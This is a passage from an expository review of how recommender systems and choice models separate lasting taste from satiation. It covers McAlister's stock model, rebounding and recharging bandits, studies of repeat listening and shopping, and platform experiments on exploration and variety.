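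In the equation, the ideal and the stock appear only as the difference $X^*_j - I_{j,t}$, so a learner that leaves out the stocks mistakes this difference for the ideal. Suppose a person's ideal stock of sweetness is 6. When their stock is 5, they want a drink with a sweetness of 1, and when it is 1, they want a drink with a sweetness of 5. A learner that averages over both occasions concludes that they like a sweetness of 3 and recommends a moderately sweet drink, which they don't want on either occasion. McAlister proved that the estimated ideal is too low by exactly the size of the stock, while the estimated weights are correct.

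To test the model, McAlister had 36 business students keep soft-drink diaries in the autumn of 1978. Twice a week they listed what they had drunk and ranked ten brands by how much they would like each at that moment. They also rated the brands for carbonation, calories, sweetness, thirst-quenching and popularity. The model also included whether each drink was a cola. McAlister fitted each student's ideals and weights to the first 50 days, then predicted their choices over the last 30. The model reproduced the rankings and predicted the later choices better than two versions of a static learner.

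This is evidence that recent consumption helps to predict choice. It is weaker evidence for the particular mechanism, because neither comparison model used consumption history. A crude rule that people avoid whatever they had last might also have beaten them. The data were also thin, with twelve numbers to estimate per student from five to eleven rankings, and 72% of the students said they considered things besides the listed attributes.

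The model's biggest gap is that it did not estimate how quickly each person recovers from satiation. McAlister's fitting procedure needed a value of $\gamma$ in advance, so she set it to one half for every student and every attribute, a choice she called arbitrary. The model also counted only soft drinks, although McAlister pointed out that cake and fruit add to a person's stock of sweetness too.

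Later work loosened some of these restrictions. *Patterns of brand choice when consumers follow a dynamic satiation process* proposed a way to fit the model to purchase data, which is much easier to get than repeated rankings. *A Threshold Model for Discontinuous Preference Change and Satiation* (2015) replaced the smooth decline in appeal with a model in which a person's preferences stay the same until satiation passes a limit, and then shift. This model fitted data from a field experiment and a panel of supermarket purchases much better than a version without the shifts. If people do behave this way, a learner might see no sign of satiation for several servings and then a sudden switch.

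### Baskets with several varieties

McAlister's model covers one choice at a time, but shoppers often buy three strawberry yogurts and two vanilla in one trip. An ordinary logit model cannot produce that basket, for a reason that Chandukala, Kim and colleagues, in *Choice Models in Marketing*, trace to the enjoyment it assumes people get from quantity. If $x_k$ is the number of units of variety $k$, the logit model corresponds to a total enjoyment of

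$$U(x) = \sum_k \psi_k x_k$$

Each unit of a variety adds the same amount of enjoyment, $\psi_k$, so the tenth strawberry yogurt is worth as much as the first. A shopper with a fixed budget then does best by spending all of it on the variety that gives the most enjoyment for the money. In the review's example, one good gives 1 unit of enjoyment and costs 1, while another gives 3 units and costs 2. A shopper with 6 to spend buys three of the second good and none of the first.

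The random noise in the logit model may change which variety a shopper chooses from one trip to the next, but they still spend the whole budget on one variety each trip.

Kim, Allenby and Rossi (2002), in *Modeling Consumer Demand for Variety*, let each further unit add less than the one before:

$$U(x) = \sum_k \psi_k\,(x_k + c_k)^{\alpha_k}$$

The exponent $\alpha_k$, called the satiation parameter, lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the formula reduces to the logit case, and the lower it is, the faster a person tires of extra units. The constant $c_k$ allows a shopper to buy none of a variety. Without it, the marginal utility of each variety would be infinite at zero units, so every shopper would buy a little of everything.

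Take a shopper who buys five yogurts at the same price, with $\psi$ at 10 for strawberry and 8 for vanilla and both constants at 1. The total enjoyment from each basket depends on $\alpha$:

| Strawberry + vanilla | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 0 | 32.5 | **58.2** |
| 4 + 1 | 33.7 | 57.5 |
| 3 + 2 | **33.9** | 56.3 |
| 2 + 3 | 33.3 | 54.7 |

The two shoppers have the same $\psi$ for each flavour, but the first buys a mixture and the second buys only strawberry. A static learner that counted pots would infer that the second shopper likes vanilla much less than the first does.

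To estimate the parameters, an analyst needs quantities and prices from many shopping trips, preferably with varying prices. A shopper who has bought the best basket cannot gain by swapping a little of one variety for another, so every variety in the basket must give the same extra enjoyment per unit of money, and the varieties left on the shelf must give less. The analyst adds random noise to the $\psi_k$ and looks for the values of $\psi_k$ and $\alpha_k$ that make the observed baskets most probable.

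Researchers call $\alpha$ a satiation parameter, but the formula doesn't include time. The model assigns the same enjoyment to five pots bought for one afternoon as to five pots bought for the next five Sundays, so it cannot represent recovery from satiation. It also cannot separate preference from satiation for someone who buys one pot each morning. Chandukala and colleagues note that when every basket contains a single variety, the model reduces to a standard choice model, which is the static learner again.

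A low $\alpha$ can also have other causes. A parent may buy vanilla for a child, or a shopper may want both flavours at home because they don't know which they will want on Thursday. Chandukala and colleagues describe a 2004 model by Dubé that is closer to the second case. It treats a basket as the sum of separate choices for future occasions, each of which can favour a different item. The same five pots could then reflect changing needs more than a dislike of repetition. Basket data alone give little basis for choosing between these explanations.

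### Rebounding bandits

The two models above learn from what people rank or buy. In another family of models, from computer science, the system picks the item and observes how much the person enjoys it. Researchers call this a *bandit* problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A player faces several machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts, and has to learn which are good while earning as much as possible. In the standard version the averages never change, so the player should eventually settle on the best arm. A music recommender built this way would eventually play only the person's favourite song.

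Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, gave each arm a satiation level that rises with use and fades with rest. For a single item,

$$s_t = \gamma\,(s_{t-1} + u_{t-1}) + z_{t-1}, \qquad \text{reward}_t = b - \lambda s_t$$

The variable $u_{t-1}$ is 1 if the person had the item in the previous period and 0 otherwise, and $z_{t-1}$ is random noise. The base reward $b$ corresponds to base preference. The retention factor $\gamma$ is the share of satiation that carries over from one period to the next, and $\lambda$ is how strongly satiation affects enjoyment. Apart from the noise, the first equation is McAlister's stock with a single attribute that only one item has.

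Suppose $\gamma = 0.5$, $\lambda = 3$ and $b = 10$, with no noise. On the first day, satiation is 0 and the reward is 10. On the second day in a row, satiation is $0.5 \times (0+1) = 0.5$, so the reward is 1.5 below its base. On the third, satiation is $0.5 \times (0.5+1) = 0.75$, and the reward is 2.25 below its base. If the daily repetition continues, satiation approaches 1, the solution to $s = 0.5(s+1)$, and the reward settles 3 points below its base. If the person then skips a day, the reward is only 1.5 below its base, and after two skipped days it is 0.75 below.

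The two parameters have different effects, but these can be hard to tell apart in a short record. With $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 1.5$, the reward falls by only 1.2 after one use, which is less than with the earlier values. But so much satiation carries over that the reward eventually falls by 6 points over a long run, twice as much as before. Someone who tested each item twice in a row would conclude that repetition lowers the reward less for this item, when over a long run it lowers it much more.

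#### When the best choice for today is good enough

A *greedy* policy always picks the item with the highest immediate reward. Leqi and colleagues proved that this is optimal if all items have the same base reward, retention factor and weight, and satiation has no random noise. The greedy policy then cycles through all the items. Each serving of an item reduces the reward from a later serving by $\lambda\gamma^{n}$, where $n$ is the number of periods between them, and cycling spreads the repeats out as evenly as possible. A system can follow this policy without knowing the parameters.

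When the items differ, choosing greedily can lower the total reward. Suppose strawberry yogurt has a base reward of 8.75 and vanilla 8, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$ for both, and a person will have one yogurt a day for three days. On the second day strawberry is worth 8.25, so a greedy chooser has it again. By the third day it is worth 8, the same as vanilla, and the total is $8.75 + 8.25 + 8 = 25$. Having vanilla on the second day and strawberry on the third gives $8.75 + 8 + 8.5 = 25.25$, because the person's satiation with strawberry partly fades in between.

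A person who plans ahead may choose vanilla on the second day to save strawberry for the third, even though they would enjoy strawberry more that day. A learner that assumes people always choose what they would enjoy most at the moment would infer that they preferred vanilla that day, and would overestimate satiation or underrate strawberry. So the learner needs an assumption about how far ahead people look, as well as assumptions about satiation.

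Planning everything in advance takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible sequences grows rapidly with the number of periods. Leqi and colleagues therefore plan $w$ periods at a time. They proved a limit on how much reward this shortcut can lose. For $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 3$, the limit is 6 points per window, or 0.6 points per period with ten-period windows. In a simulation with five arms and 30 periods, finding the full plan took 1,610 seconds. Every window length they tried up to 15 took less than two seconds and earned a similar total.

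#### Learning the parameters

If the system doesn't know the parameters, it has to learn them from the person's reactions. Leqi and colleagues' Explore-Estimate-Plan algorithm does this in three stages.

1. It serves each item many times in a row. With $K$ items and $T$ periods in all, this stage takes about $T^{2/3}$ periods, so each item gets about $T^{2/3}/K$ servings.
2. It estimates the parameters. The first serving gives the base reward $b$, because the model assumes no satiation before it. If $x_j$ is how far the reward has fallen below $b$ at serving $j$, then $x_{j+1} = \gamma x_j + \lambda\gamma$ plus noise. This is a straight line, so ordinary regression gives $\gamma$ as the slope and $\lambda\gamma$ as the intercept.
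3. It plans the remaining periods in windows, using the estimates as if they were correct.

In the example, the falls are 0, 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625. Each fall after the first is 1.5 plus half the previous one, so the slope is 0.5, the intercept is 1.5, and $\lambda = 1.5/0.5 = 3$. When the data are noisy, the errors in both parameters shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ servings.

Researchers judge such algorithms by their *regret*, the reward they lose compared with a policy that knows the parameters. Leqi and colleagues proved that the regret of Explore-Estimate-Plan grows no faster than $K^{1/2}T^{2/3}\log T$. Ignoring the logarithm, the bound on the average loss per period shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many periods. The comparison is lenient because the policy that knows the parameters starts each window with whatever satiation the algorithm has caused,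 so regret doesn't include the reward lost to that satiation in later windows.

The exploration stage would be hard on a real person. With five yogurts and 1,000 days, the algorithm would spend about 100 days exploring and serve each flavour some twenty days in a row. People would leave, or stop rating honestly, long before that. Repetition makes the mathematics simple because every gap between servings is the same length. Leqi and colleagues also consider rotating the flavours during exploration, which would be easier on people.

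The model also assumes that people arrive unsatiated. If someone ate strawberry yogurt for breakfast before signing up, the model would underestimate its base reward. The same error could occur with an unfamiliar yogurt, since the person may not yet have learned to like it at the first taste.

Even so, the model is useful for inverse reinforcement learning, which can handle satiation if its description of the situation includes what the person recently consumed. Leqi and colleagues need only two numbers per item: how far the reward had fallen at the last serving, $x$, and the number of periods since then, $n$. The expected fall today is $\gamma^n(x + \lambda)$, regardless of what the person consumed before that serving. A system given only choices would also have to infer $x$.

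### Different assumptions about recovery

In a rebounding bandit, a fixed share of the remaining satiation disappears each period. Other models assume less about how satiation fades, but most also include less detail about the past.

In recharging bandits, which Robert Kleinberg and Nicole Immorlica introduced in 2018, an item's reward depends only on how long ago the person last had it. Immorlica's summary of *Recharging Bandits* describes the reward as an increasing, concave function of that time, so a longer wait always raises the reward, but each extra day adds no more than the day before. Kleinberg and Immorlica proved that, under this assumption, a greedy policy with full knowledge of the rewards achieves at least half of the best possible total reward.

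Without concavity the guarantee disappears. Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues (2022), in *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits*, give an example with two items. The first is worth 1 after a day's rest but almost nothing, say 0.01, if it was also chosen the day before. The second is always worth 0. A greedy chooser takes the first item every day, because 0.01 beats 0, and collects about 2 points in 100 days, while alternating between the two collects 50. A crossword might behave this way, since yesterday's puzzle is nearly worthless today. Papadigenopoulos, Caramanis and Shakkottai (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs*, also drop concavity and require only that rest never lowers the reward. Even when the rewards are known, finding the best sequence is then NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it quickly in every case.

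Laforgue and colleagues' own model drops that requirement as well. Each item has a state that counts from the last time the person switched to or away from it. If they have had it three days running, the state is $-3$, and if they stopped four days ago, it is $4$. The reward can be any bounded function of the state that never rises during a run, so it can peak after a particular interval, as it might after a week for a Sunday roast.

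| Model | What the reward depends on | Assumption about recovery | Ten servings in a row, then a day off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharging | Time since the last serving | Rest always helps, with diminishing returns | Same as one serving, then a day off |
| Last-switch-dependent | Length of the current run, or time since it ended | Any bounded pattern | Same as one serving, then a day off |
| Rebounding | All past servings, with older ones counting less | A fixed share of satiation fades each period | Lower than one serving, then a day off |

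The last column matters most for separating satiation from taste. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 3$, a rebounding item is 0.75 points below base after one serving and a day off, but 1.5 points below after a long run and a day off. The other two models treat these situations as identical. A learner using either of them would average the two, so its estimate of recovery would depend on how often the person binged. Evidence from the refugees who had eaten the same rations for six months also suggests that satiation can accumulate beyond what a single day off would erase.

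Any learner also faces the problem that the value of a sequence depends on what came before it. The algorithm from Laforgue and colleagues repeats short blocks of items and looks for the best block. When comparing blocks, it leaves out the reward from each item's first appearance in a block, because earlier blocks affect that reward. The rewards from later appearances depend only on the block itself. For $K$ items, the regret against the best sequence of all grows at a rate of about $KT^{3/4}$.

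One test of the block algorithm used five simulated items. One item was worth 0.95 if exactly three steps had passed since it was last chosen, and nothing otherwise. Another was worth 0.96, but only after nine steps or more. A greedy policy chose the first item at steps 3 and 6. At step 9 it chose the second to gain an extra 0.01, which made it miss the first item's three-step interval, and it never returned to that item. The block algorithm learned to choose the first item every three steps.

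### Linked items and unknown starting points

All three bandit models treat items as unrelated, but Leqi and colleagues acknowledge that a diner tired of one restaurant's pizza will probably avoid another's too. McAlister had already solved this problem for choice models by using attributes, and recent bandit work has adopted a similar approach.

Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics*, describe each item by a list of features $u_t$ and the person by a hidden state $x_t$, which is also a list of numbers. Leaving out the noise, their model is

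$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t, \qquad \text{reward}_t = u_t^{\top} C x_t$$

The matrix $B$ describes how consuming an item changes the state, $A$ describes how the state fades, and $C$ describes how the state affects how much a person enjoys items with given features. Eating a sweet yogurt can therefore lower the reward from a sweet dessert, even if the person has never had that dessert.

The system observes only the rewards, so it has to learn the matrices without seeing the state. The influence of old choices fades geometrically, so Hwang and colleagues ignore choices older than a cutoff. They plan in blocks, using the start of each block to build up a known history. The algorithm favors blocks that could still turn out to be good given the remaining uncertainty, and it updates its estimates after each one. An earlier method for the same model went through a long exploration stage before committing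 to a plan. The new algorithm doesn't need that stage, and its regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$ instead of $T^{2/3}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Over 10,000 periods, that is 100 instead of 464. The proof assumes that the system can find the best block exactly, which may be slow in practice.

The model is better suited to choosing what to serve than to measuring what somebody likes. It has no separate term for base preference, and because the hidden state starts at zero, every item starts with an expected reward of zero. A designer could add a constant feature to every item to represent lasting appeal, but the algorithm is designed only to predict the rewards of sequences, and several combinations of $A$, $B$ and $C$ can predict the same rewards.

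Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025), in *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, do separate the lasting part from the passing part. They study health apps that send people prompts, for instance to get up and walk. Repeated prompts lose their effect, which researchers call habituation, and a break restores some of it. In their simplest version, the expected response to a prompt is

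$$C x_t + D\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the lasting effect of that type of prompt and $x_t$ is the passing state of the person. Researchers running a trial want to know $\theta$, since it tells them whether the prompt works.

Unlike Leqi and colleagues, they do not assume that people start with no satiation. The analyst estimates the initial state together with $\theta$, and they proved that this loses little information. If a share $A$ of the state survives each period, not knowing where the person started is at worst like losing $(1+A)/(1-A)$ observations, which is three when $A = 0.5$ and nineteen when $A = 0.9$. But the analyst must know in advance how fast the state builds up and fades, which McAlister had to guess.

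An algorithm that focuses on what works can also stop trying the other options before it has measured them properly. Li and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability for each option, so the system keeps trying them all. They tested the method on data from two trials, one on physical activity and one on the treatment of bipolar disorder. It had lower regret than existing methods, and the minimum probabilities kept the estimates reliable with little loss in performance. Consumer recommenders could similarly offer a favourite the person hasn't had recently from time to time, even when the model expects something else to do slightly better. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Multi-Agent Combinatorial Bandits with Nonstationary Rewards* (2025) extends the modelling of habituation and recovery to cases where a system with limited resources must choose several actions at once.

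### Satiation as the only explanation

When a person turns away from something they like, most of these models can explain it only by satiation. McAlister deliberately left out people who switch to gather information. In the bandit models, rewards fall because of what the system served, so if something else lowers them, the algorithm will count the drop as satiation or noise.

A model can mistake a shortage for satiation if it doesn't know which options were available. Suppose a person never tires of strawberry yogurt and prefers it to vanilla by 2 points on the logit scale. The morning after they eat strawberry, there is a 50% chance that none is left, in which case they take vanilla. The morning after they eat vanilla, strawberry is always available. They therefore choose strawberry 44% of the time after strawberry and 88% of the time after vanilla. A model that allows for satiation but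 doesn't know what was in the fridge will estimate a base preference gap of 0.88 and a satiation loss of 1.12, when the true values are 2 and 0.

A static learner would estimate the base gap even less accurately, at 0.45. But the learner with the satiation term would also give bad advice. After a strawberry breakfast it would predict a slight preference for vanilla, and it might not offer a full pot of strawberry to somebody who wanted it. Eating the yogurt changed the next choice by using up the yogurt, so the order of the choices looks like evidence of satiation.

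When no record of the stock exists, an analyst can fit a model that contains several explanations and see which best fits the data, though this can't test explanations left out of the model. *A Model of Stochastic Variety-Seeking* does this for different patterns of switching. Its special cases include a person who chooses with fixed probabilities and one who simply avoids the last item, and it allows the desire for variety to differ between people and between occasions. It also tests whether the variety people seek fits the satiation hypothesis, which McAlister's model assumes.

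The tests of the bandit models have a similar limitation. Leqi et al., Laforgue et al. and Hwang et al. all simulated rewards from the same kind of equations that their algorithms assume. Such a simulation can show that an algorithm recovers a retention factor of 0.5 when the rewards were generated with that factor. It takes data from people to find out whether anybody's enjoyment of yogurt falls by 1.5 points, then 2.25, with the drop levelling off at 3.

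## What do records of listening, viewing and shopping show about repetition?

Streaming services, shops and map apps keep dated records of what each person played, bought or looked up. These records mostly show that the best single guess about what a person will consume next is something they consumed very recently. If people tire of things and then recover, the records should show a different pattern, in which people avoid an item just after they have had it and come back to it later.

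### Recency and abandonment

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2014), in *The Dynamics of Repeat Consumption*, studied seven sets of records, including check-ins at places, clicks on restaurants in Google Maps, clicks on Wikipedia pages and people's last 10,000 YouTube videos. To measure how closely repeats cluster in time, they imagined a small shelf with room for a few items. If an item is already on the shelf when the person consumes it, that counts as a hit. Otherwise it goes on the shelf, replacing the item that the person will go longest without consuming again. They then counted hits after shuffling each history at random, which keeps the number of times a person had each item but breaks up the clusters. Real histories had many more hits than shuffled ones, while playlists from American radio stations had fewer hits than their shuffled versions, presumably because stations avoid playing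 a song twice in quick succession.

Their model of recency has the person copy an earlier choice, with a weight $w$ that depends on how many steps back it was. The chance that choice $i$ is item $e$ is

$$P(x_i = e) = \frac{\sum_{j<i} I(x_j = e)\,w(i-j)}{\sum_{j<i} w(i-j)}$$

where $I$ is 1 if choice $j$ was item $e$ and 0 otherwise. A song heard two and five plays ago gets $w(2)+w(5)$ in the numerator. Anderson and colleagues compared this with a static learner and with a hybrid, which multiplies each weight by a score for the item. The hybrid always predicted best, but recency alone came close and beat the static learner.

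Anderson and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of satiation in their data. The fitted weights were highest for the most recent positions and fell steadily for earlier ones. If people avoided what they had just had, the most recent weights would have been low. The combined effect of two recent plays was also almost exactly the sum of their two weights, and it would have been smaller if a second recent play put people off.

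That seems too strong as a statement about people, since pooling those with different tastes can hide satiation, as it did with the yogurt customers. Interests also come in phases. A person on holiday may check in at the same café all week and then never again. Their recent choices appear to strongly influence the next one, but the pattern has little to do with how much they enjoy the coffee the second time. Records of people looking up a restaurant on a map also don't show whether they ate there.

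A less noticed result from the same work bears directly on static learners. In the hybrid, the scores that best explained what people returned to agreed only moderately with how often they had consumed each item. The rank correlation was 0.44, so the two rankings put about 72% of pairs of items in the same order. Using raw consumption counts as the scores made predictions worse than using no scores at all.

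Benson, Kumar and Tomkins (2016), in *Modeling User Consumption Sequences*, studied how people stop consuming items they used to repeat. Most items last only a short time in a person's history, and the gaps between the last few consumptions grow longer. Their model reproduced both patterns across a broad range of datasets without including boredom, even though the lengthening gaps look like a sign of it.

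Suppose, for example, that half the gaps between plays of a song last one day and half last ten, at random. After a one-day gap, there is a 5% chance that the next play is the last. After a ten-day gap, the chance is 50%, because the person has half forgotten the song. The gap before a song's last play then averages 9.2 days, and the gap before any other play averages 4.1, even though the person enjoyed the song just as much throughout. The gaps look longer at the end only because the analyst selected songs that people stopped playing, and long gaps make stopping more likely. A lengthening gap is therefore weak evidence of satiation unless something else supports it.

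### Boredom and return

Kapoor (2014), in *Models of Dynamic User Preferences and their Applications to Recommendation and Retention*, found better evidence by separately measuring how likely people were to leave an artist after a given time with them and how likely they were to return after a given time away. The data covered a year of listening by 957 users of the music site Last.fm and recorded the artist each person played most on each day. For comparison, Kapoor simulated listeners who chose at random from their usual artists or who favoured recent ones.

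At first, real listeners left a new favourite less readily than the random listeners did, but the longer they stayed, the more likely they were to leave. After leaving, they often came straight back. The rate of return then dropped, and later rose again before levelling off. Satiation predicts this dip and recovery. The pattern is compatible with the strong recency in the 2014 data because the tendency to repeat is stronger than boredom over short periods and weaker over longer ones. It would also appear if people's interest in an artist rose and fell for other reasons, such as a new album or a change of mood.

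Kapoor then built a model that treats each song as being in one of two hidden states for a listener. The person plays the song at short intervals in the "sensitisation" state and at long intervals in the "boredom" state. The model estimates how long songs tend to stay in each state. Most listeners had repeated most songs fewer than ten times, which was too few to fit each song separately, so Kapoor grouped the songs into 25 clusters by how often people played them.

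Kapoor trained the model on three months of listening by 687 people and tested its predictions on a fourth month. Its error in predicting the logarithm of the time until the next play was 0.98, compared with 1.19 for a model that assumes people return at a constant rate. Kapoor also used the model to recommend ten familiar songs per listening session, and compared it with a recommender that gives recent plays more weight. The table shows the share of recommended songs that people went on to play.

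| Songs | Recency-weighted | Kapoor's model |
|---|---|---|
| All familiar songs | 13.3% | 16.4% |
| Songs in the sensitisation state | 18.5% | 19.6% |
| Songs returning from the boredom state | 2.2% | 5.1% |

Songs returning after a break are much harder to predict, but they made up about 77% of the familiar songs people played. A recommender that only follows recent plays will miss most of them.

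Kapoor uses "boredom" to mean a long gap between listens, but nobody asked the listeners whether they were bored. A person who likes to hear a certain song once a month, and enjoys it every time, would spend most of the year in the boredom state. Listeners may also have heard the song during the gap on the radio or at a concert, which Last.fm doesn't record.

Listening records also don't always show who chose a song. In the analysis of artists, Kapoor discarded any song that started within five seconds of the previous one ending, assuming that a playlist had started it. This filter is sensible, but it also removes albums that people deliberately played through, and it keeps songs that people clicked on because the site displayed them. To learn what people would have played unprompted, researchers would need data from periods when the site suggested nothing.

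### Skips, groceries and calendars

A skip is a more direct sign of someone's mood than a gap between listens, because the person is offered the song and turns it down. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* uses about 11 million plays and skips by 40,600 users of Deezer, another streaming service. A play counts as a listen if it lasts at least 30 seconds. Users' chance of listening to a track rather than skipping it rose until about the tenth play and then declined.

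The rise could be a mere exposure effect, but part of it may occur because people who dislike a track stop playing it early, which leaves its fans in the data. This dropout can't explain the fall. People who reach a thirtieth play are bigger fans on average than those who reach a tenth, so if anything their listening rate should be higher. The fall is fairly good evidence that people tire of songs, at least enough to skip them.

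The chance that someone replays a track also depends on the time since the last play. It is high immediately afterwards, as when people loop a song, and peaks again after about 24 hours, probably because of routines such as playing the same playlist on the way to work. Most satiation models assume that time has a smoother effect, but a steady recovery of enjoyment would not by itself explain why people are more likely to replay a song after 24 hours than after somewhat longer.

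The Deezer researchers used these patterns to weight each play, giving more weight to plays that came at a point where people usually listen through. This raised the share of held-out songs that appeared among a user's top ten recommendations from 2.39% to 2.47%. The held-out songs were all new to the user, so discounting some repeat plays slightly improved the system's predictions of what else the person would like.

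People also differ in how much new music they want. *Familiarizing with Music* (2025) matched Deezer users' listening to their answers to a questionnaire and found that those who said they were more interested in unfamiliar music did explore more of it. When they tried a new kind of music, they started with its more popular and less typical tracks. It is still an open question whether people tire of a whole style as they do of a song. The answer is important for a recommender that responds to boredom by offering a similar song.

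Repetition looks different in shopping. *CASE* (Cao, Korpeoglu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Walmart, predicts which past purchases a customer will buy next. Many earlier systems record only the order of shopping trips, so they treat trips on days 1, 8 and 36 the same as trips on days 1, 2 and 3, and their predictions don't change between trips. CASE instead marks each purchase on a calendar and looks for weekly, monthly and seasonal rhythms. Compared with the model Walmart was using, it raised the share of correct predictions among the top five by 8.6% in relative terms, and found 9.9% more of what customers bought.

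Cao and colleagues tested their model on public data from the grocery service Instacart, and its top prediction was right 55% of the time. Without the component that uses the calendar, this fell to 33%. They take the drop as proof of how much timing matters, but that component is also the only one in their design that shows how often the customer has bought the item. Ranking items by number of past purchases gets 50% right, so timing probably adds closer to five percentage points than 22.

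The time between repeats also means something different in shopping than in listening. If someone buys milk every Saturday, the week between purchases measures how fast the household drinks it. Playing a song doesn't use it up, so the time between plays could reflect recovery from satiation.

How much people repeat also depends on the kind of product. *Time-Interval-Aware Disentangled Expert Modeling for Next-Basket Recommendation* (2026) tracks the share of each basket that the customer has bought before. For groceries, this share rises as customers form habits and later falls. It averages about 3% for customers with short histories and 8% for those with long ones. For beauty products, it stays low until a customer has more than 40 entries in their history. Some of the increase is automatic, because a longer history contains more things to repeat. The researchers suggest that the later fall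 in groceries happens because customers' interests drift, but customers tiring of a product or a shop dropping it could also explain the fall.

Over much longer periods, shoppers seem to settle on a few favourites. Neiman and Vavra (2019), in *The Rise of Niche Consumption*, found that over 15 years the typical American household increasingly concentrated its spending on a few preferred products. A household could still rotate among these products from one dinner to the next, but yearly totals would not show this.

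### When should a recommender stop promoting novelty?

If people tire of the familiar, a recommender might offer them more that is new, but they could have too much of that as well. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, ask where the limit lies. Their "exploration saturation" is a different thing from satiation. It is the point at which making recommendations more novel or varied stops helping the user. If $U_u$ is the usefulness of the recommendations to user $u$, and $E_u$ is how exploratory they are, the user is saturated at level $E$ when

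$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[U_u \mid E_u = E]}{\partial E} \le 0$$

Ayiku and colleagues estimate a user's saturation point by sorting recommendation lists into groups from least to most exploratory, for instance by how evenly each list is spread over different kinds of content. The saturation point is the first group in which average usefulness is no higher than in the group before, so it can mark a plateau as well as a decline.

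Ayiku and colleagues ran four standard recommenders on two public datasets: MovieLens-1M, with about a million film ratings from 6,040 people, and listening records from 1,000 users of Last.fm. On Last.fm, as the lists became more exploratory, usefulness fell steadily with one recommender, but rose and then levelled off with another. The MovieLens curves were flatter. Ayiku and colleagues conclude that pushing novelty equally on everyone could be unfair to people with short histories, who reached saturation earliest.

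The study measures usefulness mainly by whether a list contained the item that the person went on to choose in the old records, and secondarily by whether they continued their session. But the researchers generated the lists afterwards, so nobody in the data saw them or could have tired of their novelty. A list that ranges more widely is also less likely to contain any particular item, so its hit rate can fall even if a real user would have been delighted with it. Ayiku and colleagues acknowledge that they measure behaviour and not experience, but the first measure is closer to the recommender's accuracy than to behaviour.

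The finding about individual users also has a statistical problem. Suppose exploration made no difference, and a user's averages differed from group to group only by chance. Half of all users would still show a fall at the first step, and five sixths would show one by the second. A person with a short history may also have no hits in either of the first two groups, and a change from zero to zero counts as saturation. So people with short histories might appear to saturate early only because there is less data on them. To measure how exploration affects individual users, a platform would have to vary the novelty they actually see.

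### Experiments on live platforms

Platforms run such experiments, usually as A/B tests, which compare randomly chosen groups of users. The results depend on what the tests measure and for how long. Su, Liu and colleagues at Google (2023) report in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* that when a platform explores by showing people unfamiliar videos, ordinary A/B tests often show no effect on engagement, or even a drop. They argue that these tests miss a slower benefit, because exploration helps the platform discover good videos, and having more of them improves later recommendations. They designed new experiments to capture this benefit and ran them on a short-video service with billions of users.

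This kind of exploration introduces users to new content and also helps the system learn what they like. *PIE* (2023) separates these two effects by comparing four groups of users. One group saw exploratory content and had a recommender that learned from the results. It formed 3.5% more "strong creator connections", a measure of users' ties to the people whose content they follow, than a group with no exploration. Users who saw the content without the system learning from it formed 0.55% more. Users who got a better-informed system but no exploratory content showed no clear change. On these figures, new content helped a little by itself, but most of the gain came when the system could also follow up on what people turned out to like.

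How much novelty a person wants also changes from visit to visit, so a fixed amount of variety can't match it. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) describes live tests on YouTube of a system that estimates whether a user currently wants to explore or wants something familiar, and adjusts its mix of recommendations accordingly.

The clearest published numbers come from Spotify. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analyses a two-week experiment in 2019 on 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. All of them saw a shelf of ten podcasts. For some, the shelf held the most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country. For the rest, an algorithm picked podcasts based on the music they listened to. The personalised shelf increased podcast streams by 28.9%.

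Holtz and colleagues measured variety by entropy, $-\sum_c s_c \ln s_c$, where $s_c$ is the share of a person's streams in category $c$. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, and someone who divides their streams equally between comedy and news scores 0.69. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower with the personalised shelf. Variety across users as a group was 6% higher. Individuals seemed to have become narrower in what they streamed and more different from one another.

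The narrowing may be largely an illusion, and Holtz and colleagues warn that the individual result is not causal. Most of the extra streams came from people who would not have played any podcast without the personalised shelf, and they played only about 1.5 each, which left little room for variety. When the researchers included everybody and gave people who played nothing a score of 0, the personalised shelf increased individual variety. We can also learn little about satiation from the experiment, since everyone was new to podcasts and the shelf disappeared after the first one they played.

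The personalised shelf also seemed to change what people played from other parts of the app, where everyone in the experiment got the same recommendations. This makes "unprompted" choice harder to define. If a suggestion on Monday affects what someone searches for on Thursday, the search does not reflect only their own taste either.

The evidence on whether variety keeps customers is weaker. Holtz and colleagues describe a 2020 observational study of Spotify by Anderson and others, which found that people with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. People whose listening became more varied over time did this by relying less on Spotify's algorithm. But keen music lovers probably listen widely and pay for subscriptions anyway, so the study doesn't show that a service could keep people by offering them more variety.

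There is even less evidence on what users say they feel. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) cites a 2018 study by Schnabel and others in which short-term satisfaction varied with the amount of exploration, and reports that researchers generally agree that engagement drives satisfaction in the long run. That agreement is convenient for platforms, which can count clicks much more easily than they can ask people whether they were satisfied. But a log would count ten videos watched in a row as ten successes even if the viewer later wished they had stopped at two.

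## Do people choose more variety in advance than they later want?

Usage records show what people chose on each occasion, but not what they would have chosen if asked to plan a week earlier, so researchers run experiments in which some people choose in advance and others choose at the time.

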